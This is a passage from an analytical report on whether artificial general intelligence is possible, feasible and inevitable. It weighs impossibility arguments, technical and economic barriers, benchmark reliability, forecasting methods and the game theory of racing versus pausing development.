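
Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith think the knowledge Deutsch has in mind cannot be obtained. They argued in a 2022 book that AGI is mathematically impossible. They restate the case and answer its critics in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026), an essay dated 9 October 2026.

They distinguish complex systems from merely complicated ones. A complex system evolves, exchanges energy with its surroundings, depends on context and has no stable set of possible states. They regard a human being in a natural and social environment as such a system, and intelligence as its product. They argue that mathematics can model complex systems only partially, approximately and for limited purposes. Because computers run algorithms, which implement mathematical models, they conclude that no program can reproduce what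 human intelligence does, however fast the hardware.

The formal part of their case concerns ergodicity. In an ergodic process, following one case for long enough gives the same average as averaging over all possible cases. They illustrate a non-ergodic process with a gamble described by the physicist Ole Peters, in which each round multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. The average multiplier is 1.05, so the average wealth of all players grows by 5 per cent a round. But one win and one loss together multiply a player's money by 0.9, a loss of about 5 per cent a round.

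A player who starts with £100 and wins exactly half of 100 rounds ends with about 52p. The average across all possible players is about £13,150, because a few of them win enormous sums. Someone who knew only the average would badly misjudge almost every player's result.

Landgrebe and Smith connect this with machine learning. A model learns by reducing its errors on training data, and the theory that predicts how well it will do on new data assumes that both come from the same fixed distribution. They hold that human life has no such distribution, because new situations keep arising that the training data did not represent, and that good results in training therefore do not guarantee good results later.

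The gamble shows that a non-ergodic process can still be modelled. A few lines of code can simulate it, and a learner could infer the two multipliers from a handful of rounds. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the gamble is unlike real complex systems, which they think lack its regularity. Their conclusion therefore depends on how irregular human behaviour is, which the mathematics of ergodicity does not settle. They concede that language models have learned mostly correct syntax, so human behaviour has some regularities.

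They also conclude too quickly that without a guarantee of success, failure is certain. A doctor who has learned from past patients has no guarantee of treating the next one well, but may still do so.

Landgrebe and Smith's own account of the brain raises a further difficulty. They write that the brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they call this ability intelligence. They are also strict materialists. If they are right on both points, a physical mechanism already copes with an unpredictable world without a complete mathematical model of it, and a machine with a similar mechanism would not need such a model either. They would have to show that nobody can build the mechanism without first having a complete model of it, even though the brain evolved without one.

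They reply, in effect, that intelligence requires the whole system to function, because brain disease and psychoactive drugs impair it even when they disturb only part of the brain. This shows that a brain needs its parts, but not that a differently built machine needs the same ones, just as a petrol car's dependence on spark plugs doesn't show that an electric car needs them.

### Whether physics guarantees a simulation

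Critics of Landgrebe and Smith cite the universal approximation theorem, which establishes that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain as closely as desired. They also cite a principle that Deutsch proposed in 1985, now usually called the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, which holds that a universal computer can perfectly simulate every finitely realisable physical system. Since the brain is presumably such a system, a computer could simulate it.

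Landgrebe and Smith are right that the universal approximation theorem proves little about AGI. A suitable network may exist that no training method can find. The theorem also assumes a fixed function, and they doubt that intelligent behaviour is one. But they accept that the networks' capacity to represent functions is not the obstacle.

One reply to the argument from physics is that the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle is a conjecture. This is correct, so nobody can claim to have proved that AGI is possible on a computer. But a conjecture can still be well supported, and even if this one were false, a machine other than a conventional computer might still be intelligent.

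They also argue that a simulation needs the right equations and starting conditions, which for a brain would mean specifying the quantum state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and of their surroundings. Nobody can measure all that. This is a strong objection to copying a particular brain exactly, but AGI doesn't require an exact copy. A person's temperature varies during the day, which disturbs the motion of practically every particle in the brain, yet the person remains intelligent. Most of the microscopic detail therefore cannot matter to intelligence. An emulator would need to capture the detail that does matter, and nobody yet knows how much of it there is.

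Their last reply is that even a perfect simulation of one brain would follow only one path through an unpredictable world, so it could not forecast that world. That is a higher standard than people meet, since each person also follows a single path and forecasts the world badly. If a simulated brain received sights and sounds and responded to them as the original would, it would already match that person's intelligence.

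Landgrebe and Smith say they do not consider the dynamics of a complex system uncomputable once those dynamics are known. They claim that people cannot obtain the necessary models in practice, and write that this is compatible with simulation being possible in principle. Although they call AGI mathematically impossible, by the definitions used here they are arguing that it is not feasible. If they are right, the second premise of the argument for inevitability fails, but the first may still be true.

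### What benchmarks can show

Landgrebe and Smith also answer the empirical objection that AI models must be acquiring general abilities because they keep scoring higher on tests of reasoning and expert knowledge. They reply that many of the tests are unreliable. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on real software problems. Its staff had examined 138 problems that a strong model did not solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. They also found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the reference solutions, which suggests the models had seen them in training.

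Leading models scored about 23 per cent on SWE-bench Pro when it was released, compared with over 70 per cent for similar models on the older test. SWE-bench Pro was designed to avoid problems that were in the models' training data, but it is also harder, and Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that this explains some of the gap. They also cite a study in which researchers hid wrong options from multiple-choice questions and commercial models correctly guessed what the missing options were, which is hard to explain unless the questions were in their training data.

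This evidence justifies distrusting individual scores, which can be too high or too low. Leaked solutions inflate them, and tests that reject correct solutions, one of the flaws OpenAI found, lower them. Landgrebe and Smith themselves say it would be a mistake to treat broken benchmarks as proof that AGI is impossible.

They also predict that properly designed tests will show that machines cannot cope with sequences of text absent from their training material. The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, announced six weeks after their essay, is difficult to reconcile with this prediction. Claude could not have copied the proof from its training data, because no proof was known. The proof does not establish general intelligence, but it counts against the view that models can only recombine solutions from their training data.

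### A proof that learning human behaviour is intractable

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make a more precise argument in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, where they claim to prove that building human-like AI is computationally intractable. They assume that human cognition is a form of computation. This implies that an algorithm that behaves like a person exists, so their argument is about whether anyone could find it.

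"Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" describes an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works in ideal conditions. Ingenia can draw examples from a distribution of human behaviour, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. The data contain no errors, and Ingenia may use any learning method, including methods nobody has invented yet. Ingenia must find a program, no longer than some limit K, that behaves like a person slightly more often than random guessing would.

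The standard for success is extremely low. Suppose there are 1,000 possible behaviours and people would display 10 of them in a given situation. A random guess is then human-like 1 per cent of the time. The program has to beat this by a margin that may shrink as situations take longer to describe, but no faster than one over some fixed power of the description's length. If describing a situation takes 100 bits and the margin is 1/100², then 1.01 per cent is enough. Ingenia does not have to succeed every time either, as long as the chance of success shrinks no faster than the margin is allowed to.

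A problem is intractable if the time needed to solve it grows faster than any fixed power of its size. For a problem of size n = 100, a method that takes n³ steps needs a million steps, while a method that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰. At a billion steps a second, the second method would take about 40 trillion years.

To show that Ingenia's task is intractable, van Rooij and colleagues relate it to another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. In this problem, someone receives examples that each pair a string of n bits with a single bit, and is promised that either a small, efficient program predicts the single bit perfectly or no small program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to say which is true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most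 computer scientists believe that no fast general method exists for NP-hard problems, but this is an unproven conjecture, and the intractability of Ingenia's task depends on it.

The proof then runs as follows:

1. Suppose that some fast method could solve Ingenia's task.
2. Give it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance as if they were human behaviour, and run it many times.
3. Test each resulting program on fresh examples and keep the best.
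4. If the best program does noticeably better than chance, a perfect program must exist. If it does not, there is very probably no such program.
5. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so no fast method for Ingenia's task exists.

Van Rooij and colleagues infer that the chance of building anything like a human mind in the next few decades is astronomically small, and that existing AI systems are "decoys". They do not deny that AGI is possible in principle, but they quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are too, and that "possible in principle bakes no bread".

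### What the proof leaves out

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap between the theorem and this conclusion. The proof assumes a method that works on any distribution from which a computer can draw examples efficiently. Human behaviour is only one such distribution, and it is highly structured. A method might therefore learn human behaviour well but fail on the artificial examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, in which case step 2 would not work.

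Guerzhoy shows the gap by applying the proof to other tasks. Nothing in the mathematics refers specifically to people, so the same reasoning would show that computers cannot feasibly learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a well-known image collection, even though they learned to do so years ago. The reasoning would even apply to the trivial task of sorting pictures by whether their average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255.

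The theorem therefore shows that no fast method can learn everything, which computer scientists already knew. To repair the argument, someone would have to define the distribution of human-like behaviour mathematically and prove that it is hard to learn. They would also have to account for inductive biases, the assumptions that lead a learning method to favour some patterns over others. Convolutional neural networks, for example, have biases that suit natural images.

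Children learn human behaviour from messy, limited data in less than twenty years, starting with brains that evolution has shaped. A system with the right starting point can therefore learn human behaviour. This doesn't show that engineers can find an equally good starting point, and Guerzhoy accepts that they may never find one.

A defender of the proof might answer that people can carry out almost any algorithm, including encryption, so human behaviour must contain parts that no machine could learn. Guerzhoy replies that people have limited working memory and usually carry out long algorithms on paper. Learning becomes easier if the data include the written steps, but without them the task may become unnatural, like predicting a message encrypted with a secret key. People cannot do that either, so a machine's failure would not count against AGI.

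Van Rooij and colleagues call their result a lower bound on the difficulty of the real problem because they gave Ingenia perfect data and an easy target. It is not a true lower bound, because they also made the task harder by requiring success on every distribution. They say that existing systems fail to meet the easy target. But a chatbot's answer to a simple question is usually something a person would write, which is almost never true of a random string of letters, so it's hard to maintain that current models do no better than chance. No single success can refute the theorem, though, because it concerns how the computation required grows as situations become more complex.

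The proof also covers only attempts to learn from examples of behaviour. Someone who emulated a brain would have information about its internal structure, which Ingenia lacks. Even a repaired proof would not rule out achieving AGI that way.

Guerzhoy agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI inevitable, and he does not claim to have shown that it is achievable. They argue that anyone who calls it inevitable must show that a tractable method exists and that they have it. It is reasonable to ask this of someone who claims certainty, but not of someone who only considers AGI likely.

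### Capability, understanding and consciousness

Searle's objection would apply even to a machine that behaved exactly like a person. In his best-known thought experiment, he imagines sitting in a room and answering questions written in Chinese, which he doesn't know, by following a rulebook for manipulating the characters. To people outside, the answers look like those of a native speaker. Searle argues that he still wouldn't understand Chinese, and that a computer running the same program wouldn't either, because it too would only be manipulating symbols.

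In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in a gigantic stored list. Its answers would be sensible, but few people would call it intelligent.

Chalmers sets both objections aside by measuring intelligence entirely by behaviour and dispositions to behave. He argues that systems whose outputs appeared superintelligent would transform the world whether or not they were conscious or truly intelligent. This report's working definition of AGI is similar, because it refers to how well a system performs cognitive tasks. On that definition, the Chinese room is no obstacle, because Searle assumes that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's and asks what is still missing.

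He has often compared simulated thinking to a simulated storm, which leaves everything dry. But a simulated calculator produces real sums. Similarly, if every step of the Riemann proof follows, it is a proof whether or not Claude understood any of it. Consciousness might be more like rain, and the proof is not evidence either way.

Anyone who defines AGI as requiring understanding needs an answer to Searle. Chalmers argues that a system that duplicated the brain's internal computational structure, as well as its outputs, would also have the important internal aspects of a mind. Block's machine would fail this test because it looks up replies in a list, which is nothing like what a brain does. Philosophers still disagree about whether Chalmers is right. But even Searle's view allows for a machine that understands, as long as it has the right causal powers and does not merely run a program.

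### Possible by some route

The strongest remaining reason to doubt that AGI is possible in principle is that the mind might have a non-physical part that nobody can copy. If there is even a 1 per cent chance of this, we can't be 99 per cent confident in all four premises together unless we are certain of the other three. But most of the critics discussed here don't rely on this possibility. Landgrebe and Smith are materialists, and van Rooij and colleagues assume that cognition is computation.

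Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, observe that people a generation ago would have considered many of today's AI systems impossible. This is a reason to examine new claims of impossibility carefully, but it doesn't refute them. Inventors have disproved many such claims, but some are true, such as the claim that perpetual-motion machines are impossible.

The existence of brains supports the claim that some route to AGI exists, but does not show which one. Chalmers lists brain emulation, artificial evolution, machine learning and direct programming. He doubts that direct programming will succeed and rules out none of the others, though he admits that every path had proved surprisingly difficult by 2010. Sublime (2024), in *The AI Race*, argues that deep neural networks are a poor basis for AGI. He points out that AlphaStar, a program that beat leading players of the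 video game StarCraft II, could not at first adapt to unfamiliar maps, which even weak human players do easily. If he is right, AGI is still possible but will require another method. The existence of brains cannot settle whether he is right, because that depends on what deep neural networks can do.

The argument from the brain also doesn't show when AGI might be built. It was as good in 1850, when nobody could have built a computer, as it is now, because brains were just as physical and intelligent then.

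## Whether any technical or economic barrier could stop it

People who call AGI inevitable expect researchers and companies to overcome every remaining obstacle in time, whether it is a lack of knowledge, machines or money. They usually reason that somebody will eventually build AGI because no known barrier would prevent it.

One gap in this inference is that a barrier may exist without anyone knowing of it. Suppose someone starts out 20 per cent confident that a prohibitive barrier exists. If research so far had a 50 per cent chance of revealing such a barrier, finding none should lower that confidence to about 11 per cent. If the chance was 90 per cent, confidence should fall to about 2 per cent. Finding no barrier is weaker evidence when the search was less thorough, and engineers often learn what prevents a machine from working only when they try to build it.

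A barrier that only delays AGI can disprove a prediction that it will arrive by a given date, but not the claim that it will arrive eventually, as long as people keep trying and civilisation lasts.

### The completion conjecture

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) conjectures that if scientific and technological development does not effectively stop, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He calls this the "technological completion conjecture", and by a possible technology he means one consistent with physical laws and material constraints.

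He argues that researchers' short-term choices have more effect on the order in which capabilities arrive than on which ones eventually arrive. A neglected technology gets easier to develop as instruments and general understanding improve, until "even a tiny effort" is enough. For example, sequencing the first human genome took an international project more than a decade, but a single laboratory can now sequence one in a day.

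Bostrom says the conjecture could be false if a technology is possible but so difficult that even an indefinitely long effort would fail, or if people never develop a technology that they could have. He also allows that a reader may accept the conjecture in general and look for exceptions. AGI could be an exception even if nearly every other capability arrives, so the conjecture can't settle the matter without a separate reason to think AGI is not unusually hard. The historical record is a biased guide because people remember completed technologies better than possible ones that nobody managed to build.

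The author Sam Harris made a similar argument for a general audience in a 2016 talk. His case for superintelligence rests on three assumptions: intelligence is information processing in physical systems, people will keep improving their machines, and humans are not near the peak of possible intelligence. Only the first two apply to AGI. He says the speed of progress does not matter, because "any progress is enough to get us into the end zone".

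Harris's argument contains an arithmetic mistake, because progress can continue for ever without reaching AGI. Suppose AGI requires 100 units of progress, and researchers achieve 10 units in the first year, 8 in the second and 6.4 in the third, with each year's gain 20 per cent smaller than the last. They make progress every year, but the total never exceeds 50. His argument also has to assume that gains do not shrink too fast, which is a claim about technology that his three assumptions leave out.

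Harris also says that only something terrible enough to destroy civilisation as we know it could stop the improvement permanently. In an earlier version, *Can We Avoid a Digital Apocalypse?* (2015), he similarly says that people will keep producing better computers unless they destroy themselves or meet their end some other way. In neither version does he address the possibility that the work becomes too expensive to be worth continuing, or that people decide to stop.

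### Fusion power

Fusion power, one of Deutsch's examples of something physically possible, is a good test of the inference. Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, as in the Sun. Governments have wanted a fusion power station since the 1950s, but nobody has built one.

In *Fusion power's future*, Turchi (2022) recalled from sixty years in the field that the reactor was ten years away when the research programmes were ten years old, and twenty years away when they were twenty years old. On that pattern, the promised date slipped by two years for every year that passed.

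Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023), in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, tested the old joke that fusion is always thirty years away against 45 publications from 1985 to 2022. Their fitted trend suggests that researchers thought fusion was 19.3 years away around 1993, 28.3 around 2003, 27.8 around 2013 and 17.8 in 2023. The expected date therefore moved from about 2012 to 2031 and then to 2041, where it remained in 2023. The data are rough, however, because Takeda and colleagues counted repetitions of the joke as forecasts. For example, they recorded a 2021 article's remark that a working reactor is always just thirty years away as an estimate of thirty years.

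Whether fusion has produced net energy depends on which energy inputs are counted. According to Shankland (2026), in *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*, only the National Ignition Facility in California, which fires lasers at fuel pellets, has released more fusion energy than was delivered to the fuel. In the Belfer Center's *Notes on the Recent Hype about Imminence of Commercial Fusion Energy* (2024, updated January 2026), the physicist John Holdren counts all the electricity the facility draws. Its best shot, in April 2025, released 8.6 megajoules. By an optimistic estimate, that could be converted into 5 megajoules of electricity, about an eightieth of what the shot consumed.

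Holdren lists further obstacles to fusion power. The facility manages two shots a day at best, while a power station would need about ten a second. The pellets cost around $10,000 each when he last looked, so at 5 megajoules a shot the fuel alone would cost about $7,200 per kilowatt-hour. Reactors that confine the fuel with magnets are closer, but the best result from the Joint European Torus still fell short of true breakeven by a factor of about 70.

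Shankland's employer, the American company Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), is building a magnetic machine called SPARC, designed to exceed a Q of 10. In August 2026 Shankland wrote that SPARC would start operating "in coming months". A month later the company's chief science officer said it would start in 2027 and that the company's first power station would join the grid in the early 2030s (Khaleej Times, *US fusion firm orders record 10,000km of superconducting tape from Japan’s Fujikura*, 2026). Holdren would bet against any successful commercial reactor before 2050.

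A working fusion reactor may still not sell. Most of the cost of fission power comes from building and maintaining the plant, and Holdren expects the same of fusion, so cheap fuel would not guarantee cheap electricity. If other clean sources stay cheaper, fusion power stations could remain unbuilt even if they are possible and well understood.

AGI has a large commercial advantage over fusion because AI companies can sell each model while they develop the next, whereas a half-finished fusion reactor generates no electricity to sell. Fusion has also had far less money. Holdren estimates that almost seventy years of worldwide fusion research cost many tens of billions of dollars, a small fraction of what the largest technology companies now spend on AI infrastructure in a year.

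### Molecular assemblers

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler described assemblers, machines that would build objects to atomic precision by guiding reactive molecules into place. He thought their arrival was almost inevitable unless worldwide destruction or worldwide controls prevented it, because each step towards them would bring immediate rewards and put the next step within reach. He took living cells as evidence that such machines were possible, since ribosomes already assemble proteins according to genetic instructions.

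The chemist Richard Smalley objected in 2001 that mechanical fingers made of atoms would be too thick to work in such a small space and too sticky to let go. Drexler replied that assemblers, like ribosomes, would not need such fingers. No experiment settled the argument. Forty years after Drexler's book, chemists can design new proteins and fold DNA into chosen shapes, but nobody has built a general-purpose assembler.

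Drexler relied on what he called "theoretical applied science", which uses simulation and established physics to study machines that nobody can yet build. Bostrom considers this arguably the best available method for judging feasibility, though he accepts that it won't always give a definite answer. The method is better at showing that a finished machine would work than at finding a sequence of affordable steps towards it. Assemblers may yet arrive through protein design, as Bostrom's conjecture would suggest, but they have not arrived so far, despite the expectation that each step would pay for the next.

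### Computing power, electricity, chips and money

The human brain gives a rough idea of how much computing power AGI might need. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimate that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, and that 2023 computer hardware was about 100,000 times less energy-efficient. The brain runs on roughly 20 watts, so a computer doing the same work would draw about 2 megawatts.

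In *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, the research institute Epoch AI put the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest operating in September, at about 946 megawatts. That would power about 470 artificial brains at 2 megawatts each. But Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think AGI could need anywhere from 10,000 times less computation than a brain to 10,000 times more, and they leave a 20 per cent chance that the answer lies outside that range. Colossus 2 could run almost five million human-equivalents at the low end of the range, but not even one at the high end. Electricity might therefore be no obstacle or a crippling one, depending on how efficient the software turns out to be.

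They expect hardware to improve at most about 100-fold in fifteen years, because transistors are approaching limits set by semiconductor physics. Those limits don't apply to every possible device, since the brain runs on 20 watts. The number of chips AGI would need is also uncertain. If it needed about 100,000 silicon wafers, they think manufacturing them would be easy, but if it needed a billion, the investment would be nearly impossible.

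Demand for chips has since grown enormously. In *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (August 2026), Fortune reported that data centres accounted for $89 billion of Nvidia's revenue that quarter. Because so many chips are made in Taiwan, a Chinese invasion could halt most of the world's output of AI chips. Other countries could build factories over the following years, so this would cause a long delay rather than a permanent stop.

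Money is the barrier most likely to slow progress soon. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, up 77 per cent on the previous year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. At that growth rate, their spending would exceed the world's current annual output, roughly $120 trillion, in about nine years, so growth must slow well before then. In a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his series on AI and compute, the philosopher Toby Ord expected "appreciable slowing" from 2027. Slower growth in spending would delay AGI, but would prevent it only if the remaining work cost more than investors and governments would ever pay.

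### Data and missing ideas

Language models first learn by predicting human-written text, which is in limited supply. Epoch AI has estimated that developers could run out of it around 2028. Models can generate more text, but Fisher and Severini cite research by Shumailov and colleagues on "model collapse", in which models trained on their own output get worse.

In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Tsvi debates the problem with another researcher, Abram, who puts the chance of a self-improving general intelligence by 2029 at around 50 per cent. Abram accepts that imitation alone would leave models at roughly human level. But he points out that developers have already changed their methods twice, first training models on human judgements of which answers were better, and then on problems whose answers a computer can check. With the second method, a model makes many attempts and learns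 from the successful ones, so it can produce useful training data that no person wrote. Abram also cites the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers trained models on about as much language as a person learns from and matched GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019.

Automatic checking suits some fields much better than others. The proof checker Lean either accepts a proof or rejects it, which helps explain why AI has advanced so quickly in mathematics. No program can grade a management decision in the same way, because the results take years to appear and nobody knows what the alternative would have led to. AGI requires breadth, and if such work stays hard to grade, the shortage of data could hold models back on some cognitive tasks long after they surpass people at others.

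Tsvi thinks the larger problem is a lack of ideas. He argues that evolution found many of the algorithms behind human intelligence through an immense search, and that people have found few of them. He questions whether models' mastery of many new tasks justifies assuming they will soon master truly novel ones. Abram conceded at the time that models' proofs of new theorems usually contained a basic logical error. The Riemann proof has made that example outdated, but Alpöge chose which approaches to try, so it is less clear whether Claude could have found the important ideas alone.

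A participant in their debate compared AI research to whack-a-mole. Whenever researchers fix one weakness in the models, critics can name another, so there are probably more that nobody has thought of yet. Abram answered that capability researchers can fail and try again. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a single failure would end the project, but it does not show how many attempts researchers will need or whether they have the resources for them all. Abram also argued that models need not overcome every weakness themselves, provided they become good enough at AI research to speed up the remaining work.

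### What the measurements show

METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks they can complete. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a horizon of 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for its GPT-5, released in August 2025. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR put the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. A correction in March had lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent, which is small compared with the growth.

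In January, METR calculated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months since 2019. Later estimates by the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic were closer to four months. Going from 16 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes about seven doublings, which is 28 months at the four-month rate and 49 months at the seven-month rate. If the trend continues at all, slowing from the four-month rate to the seven-month rate would add less than two years.

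METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable because its tests contain too few tasks that long. The tasks come mainly from software and related work, and computers can score most of them. A 50 per cent success rate is also low for real work. A project requiring ten such tasks in a row would succeed about once in a thousand attempts if the model could not detect and correct its failures.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks on one scale. GPT-4 scored 125.8, GPT-5 scored 150 and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 167. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, with no sign of levelling off. However, no point on the scale marks AGI, and the index inherits the faults of the benchmarks it combines. These results are strong evidence against the claim that progress has already stalled, but they can't show how far progress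 will go.

### Exponentials and S-curves

Kurzweil and Modis disagree about this. In the standard S-curve, the growth rate is r(1 − x/L), where x is the current level, L is the ceiling and r is the initial rate. When x is 1 per cent of the ceiling, the growth rate is still 99 per cent of r, and at 10 per cent of the ceiling it is 90 per cent of r. It is therefore almost impossible to distinguish the early part of the curve from an exponential, or to tell from it where the ceiling is.

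Fisher and Severini argue that Modis's S-curves suit quantities with a natural maximum, such as the percentage of people who use the internet. Technology as a whole has no obvious maximum, so anyone who fits an S-curve to it to find a ceiling has already assumed that one exists.

Kurzweil replies that a new technology takes over when an old one levels off, and the history of computing gives this some support. Processor clock speeds stopped rising quickly in the mid-2000s because chips got too hot, and manufacturers turned to running many operations in parallel. But a succession of S-curves adds up to exponential growth only under certain conditions.

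If each new technology multiplies capability by ten and takes ten years to develop, growth is exponential. If the first takes ten years but each later one takes twice as long as the last, the first three take 70 years and the fourth takes another 80. Progress then has no ceiling, but it becomes very slow. If instead the gains shrink, so that each technology's multiplier is the square root of the previous one (10, then about 3.2, then about 1.8), the total improvement never exceeds a factor of 100, however many technologies follow.

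Evidence that new ideas take more and more research effort supports the pessimists. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom and colleagues (2020) found that sustaining Moore's Law took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. According to Fisher and Severini's account of these findings, research productivity across the economy may be halving about every 13 years.

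If research productivity kept halving every 13 years and research effort stayed constant, total future growth would equal only about 19 years of growth at today's rate. If AGI needed 10 more years of growth at today's rate, it would take about 14 years to arrive. If it needed 25, it would never arrive, even if research continued and met no absolute barrier. Research effort would have to grow by about 5.5 per cent a year to offset the decline, and investment in AI has recently grown much faster than that. AI systems that did research themselves could add still more effort. The 13-year figure is also for the whole economy and may be a poor guide to AI.

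Fisher and Severini describe three possible futures: stagnation if bottlenecks grow faster than innovations, a steady state if they grow at the same rate, and singularity if they grow more slowly. They define a bottleneck as a lack of innovation in one part of the economy that holds back others, as when a shortage of electricity leaves new chips idle. They note that the world could move between these conditions over time.

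They associate Kurzweil's accelerating returns with the third future. AGI could arrive in any of these futures, even stagnation, as the 14-year example shows, because its arrival depends on how much more progress is needed. Steady or accelerating progress would reach AGI as long as it is feasible and people keep working on it, but stagnation could stop short of it permanently.

### Multiplying ten probabilities

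In a paper for a forecasting contest, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated the chance of "transformative AGI" by 2043. They defined this strictly, as AI that can perform nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less and is already in use on a large scale. They estimated the chance of each of ten necessary steps, assuming that the earlier ones succeed, and multiplied the results.

| Step | Probability | Running product |
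|---|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGIs can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| People invent cheap, capable robots and produce them at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail the work | 70% | 0.7% |
| Delay caused by AI does not derail it | 90% | 0.7% |
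| War does not derail it | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% | 0.4% |
| A severe depression does not derail it | 95% | 0.4% |

The method is very sensitive to small changes in the estimates. The ten estimates have a geometric mean of about 58 per cent, while ten steps at 93 per cent each would give a combined probability of 48 per cent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that any framework that multiplies ten probabilities "is almost fated to produce low odds".

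The calculation would be badly wrong if the steps depended on one another and the estimates ignored this. Suppose AGI is equally likely to be easy, giving each of ten steps a 90 per cent chance of success, or hard, giving each a 26 per cent chance. Each step then has an overall chance of 58 per cent, and multiplying ten of these together gives 0.4 per cent. The true probability that all ten succeed is about 17 per cent, because the steps tend to succeed together if AGI is easy.

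Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that they did account for this. For example, they assumed that a world on course for AGI would build chip factories and power stations much faster than the world does today, and would also face a higher risk of war and regulation. Their defence is sound in principle, but it depends on whether each adjustment was large enough, and people find it hard to estimate the chance of a tenth step succeeding while assuming that the first nine already have.

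The running cost is a good example. Their figure of 16 per cent starts from the brain's computation. Suppose instead that AGI descends from today's language models. A model that used a trillion parameters for each fragment of a word, and wrote 50 fragments a second, would need about 10¹⁴ operations a second, a millionth of their lower estimate for the brain. If the first step succeeds by this route, the third step becomes far more likely than 16 per cent, even if the system has to make many attempts at each problem.

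AGI in the broader sense used here does not require all of these steps. A system could match people across a wide range of cognitive tasks without robots, while costing well over $25 an hour to run, and before anyone produced it in large numbers. If only the first two steps and the five possible derailments count, the paper's own figures imply a probability of about 9 per cent by 2043. If faster learning is also unnecessary, the probability is about 23 per cent.

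Several steps look more likely than they did in 2023. The growth in time horizons and the Riemann proof make the algorithms more likely, and investment has expanded the supply of chips and power. The case for faster learning is weaker, because models still need far more data than people do. If, for illustration, the first three steps rise to 90, 60 and 60 per cent, the expansion of chips and power rises to 70 per cent, and the others stay the same, the probability of transformative AGI is about 5 per cent. That is more than twelve times the original estimate but still low. For AGI in the broader sense, the same changes give 20 per cent if faster learning is necessary and 34 per cent if it isn't.

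Allyn-Feuer and Sanders consider AGI likely, and think transformative AGI is much more likely after 2043 than before. Economies recover from depressions, and countries rebuild after most wars. But a government that banned work on AGI could renew the ban for as long as it had the power and the will.

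## Whether people could choose not to build it

A ban on AGI would have to stop people who have strong reasons to break it. Vinge thought nobody would resist those reasons. His argument about competition is still the main support for the third premise, that someone will always want to build AGI and be free to do so.

In *Why is AGI/ASI Inevitable?*, a post on the internet forum LessWrong, a newcomer named Amy asked whether people could simply decide not to build it. Several respondents thought that people could in theory but doubted that they would. Each step towards more powerful AI earns its builder a great deal of money, while a catastrophe would harm everyone. Preventing AGI requires everyone who could build it to refrain, including people who think it is safe. A company or country that stops alone gives up the gains and still faces the danger, because a rival carries on. One respondent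 contrasted this with war, which is fairly rare because it usually does all sides more harm than good, whereas AI stays profitable until the disaster happens.

### When rivals would rather build

Borretti treats this as an argument from the prisoner's dilemma, a puzzle in which two parties each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Whether AGI is such a dilemma depends on how dangerous the rivals think it is.

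Suppose two rivals can each build AGI or pause. A side that builds alone gains 10 and the other loses 10, but if both build, neither gains a lead. A catastrophe is equally likely whether one side builds or both do, and would make each side lose 100. The table gives the average result for one side.

| Risk of catastrophe if anyone builds | Your choice | Rival pauses | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|---|
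| 5% | Pause | 0 | −15 |
| 5% | Build | +5 | −5 |
| 20% | Pause | 0 | −30 |
| 20% | Build | −10 | −20 |

At a risk of 5 per cent, each side does better by building, whatever its rival does, so both build and end up at −5, although both would have been better off pausing. At 20 per cent, building is worse if the rival pauses, so an agreement to pause would suit both sides and neither would gain by breaking it. But a side that expects the other to build should build too, because −20 is better than −30.

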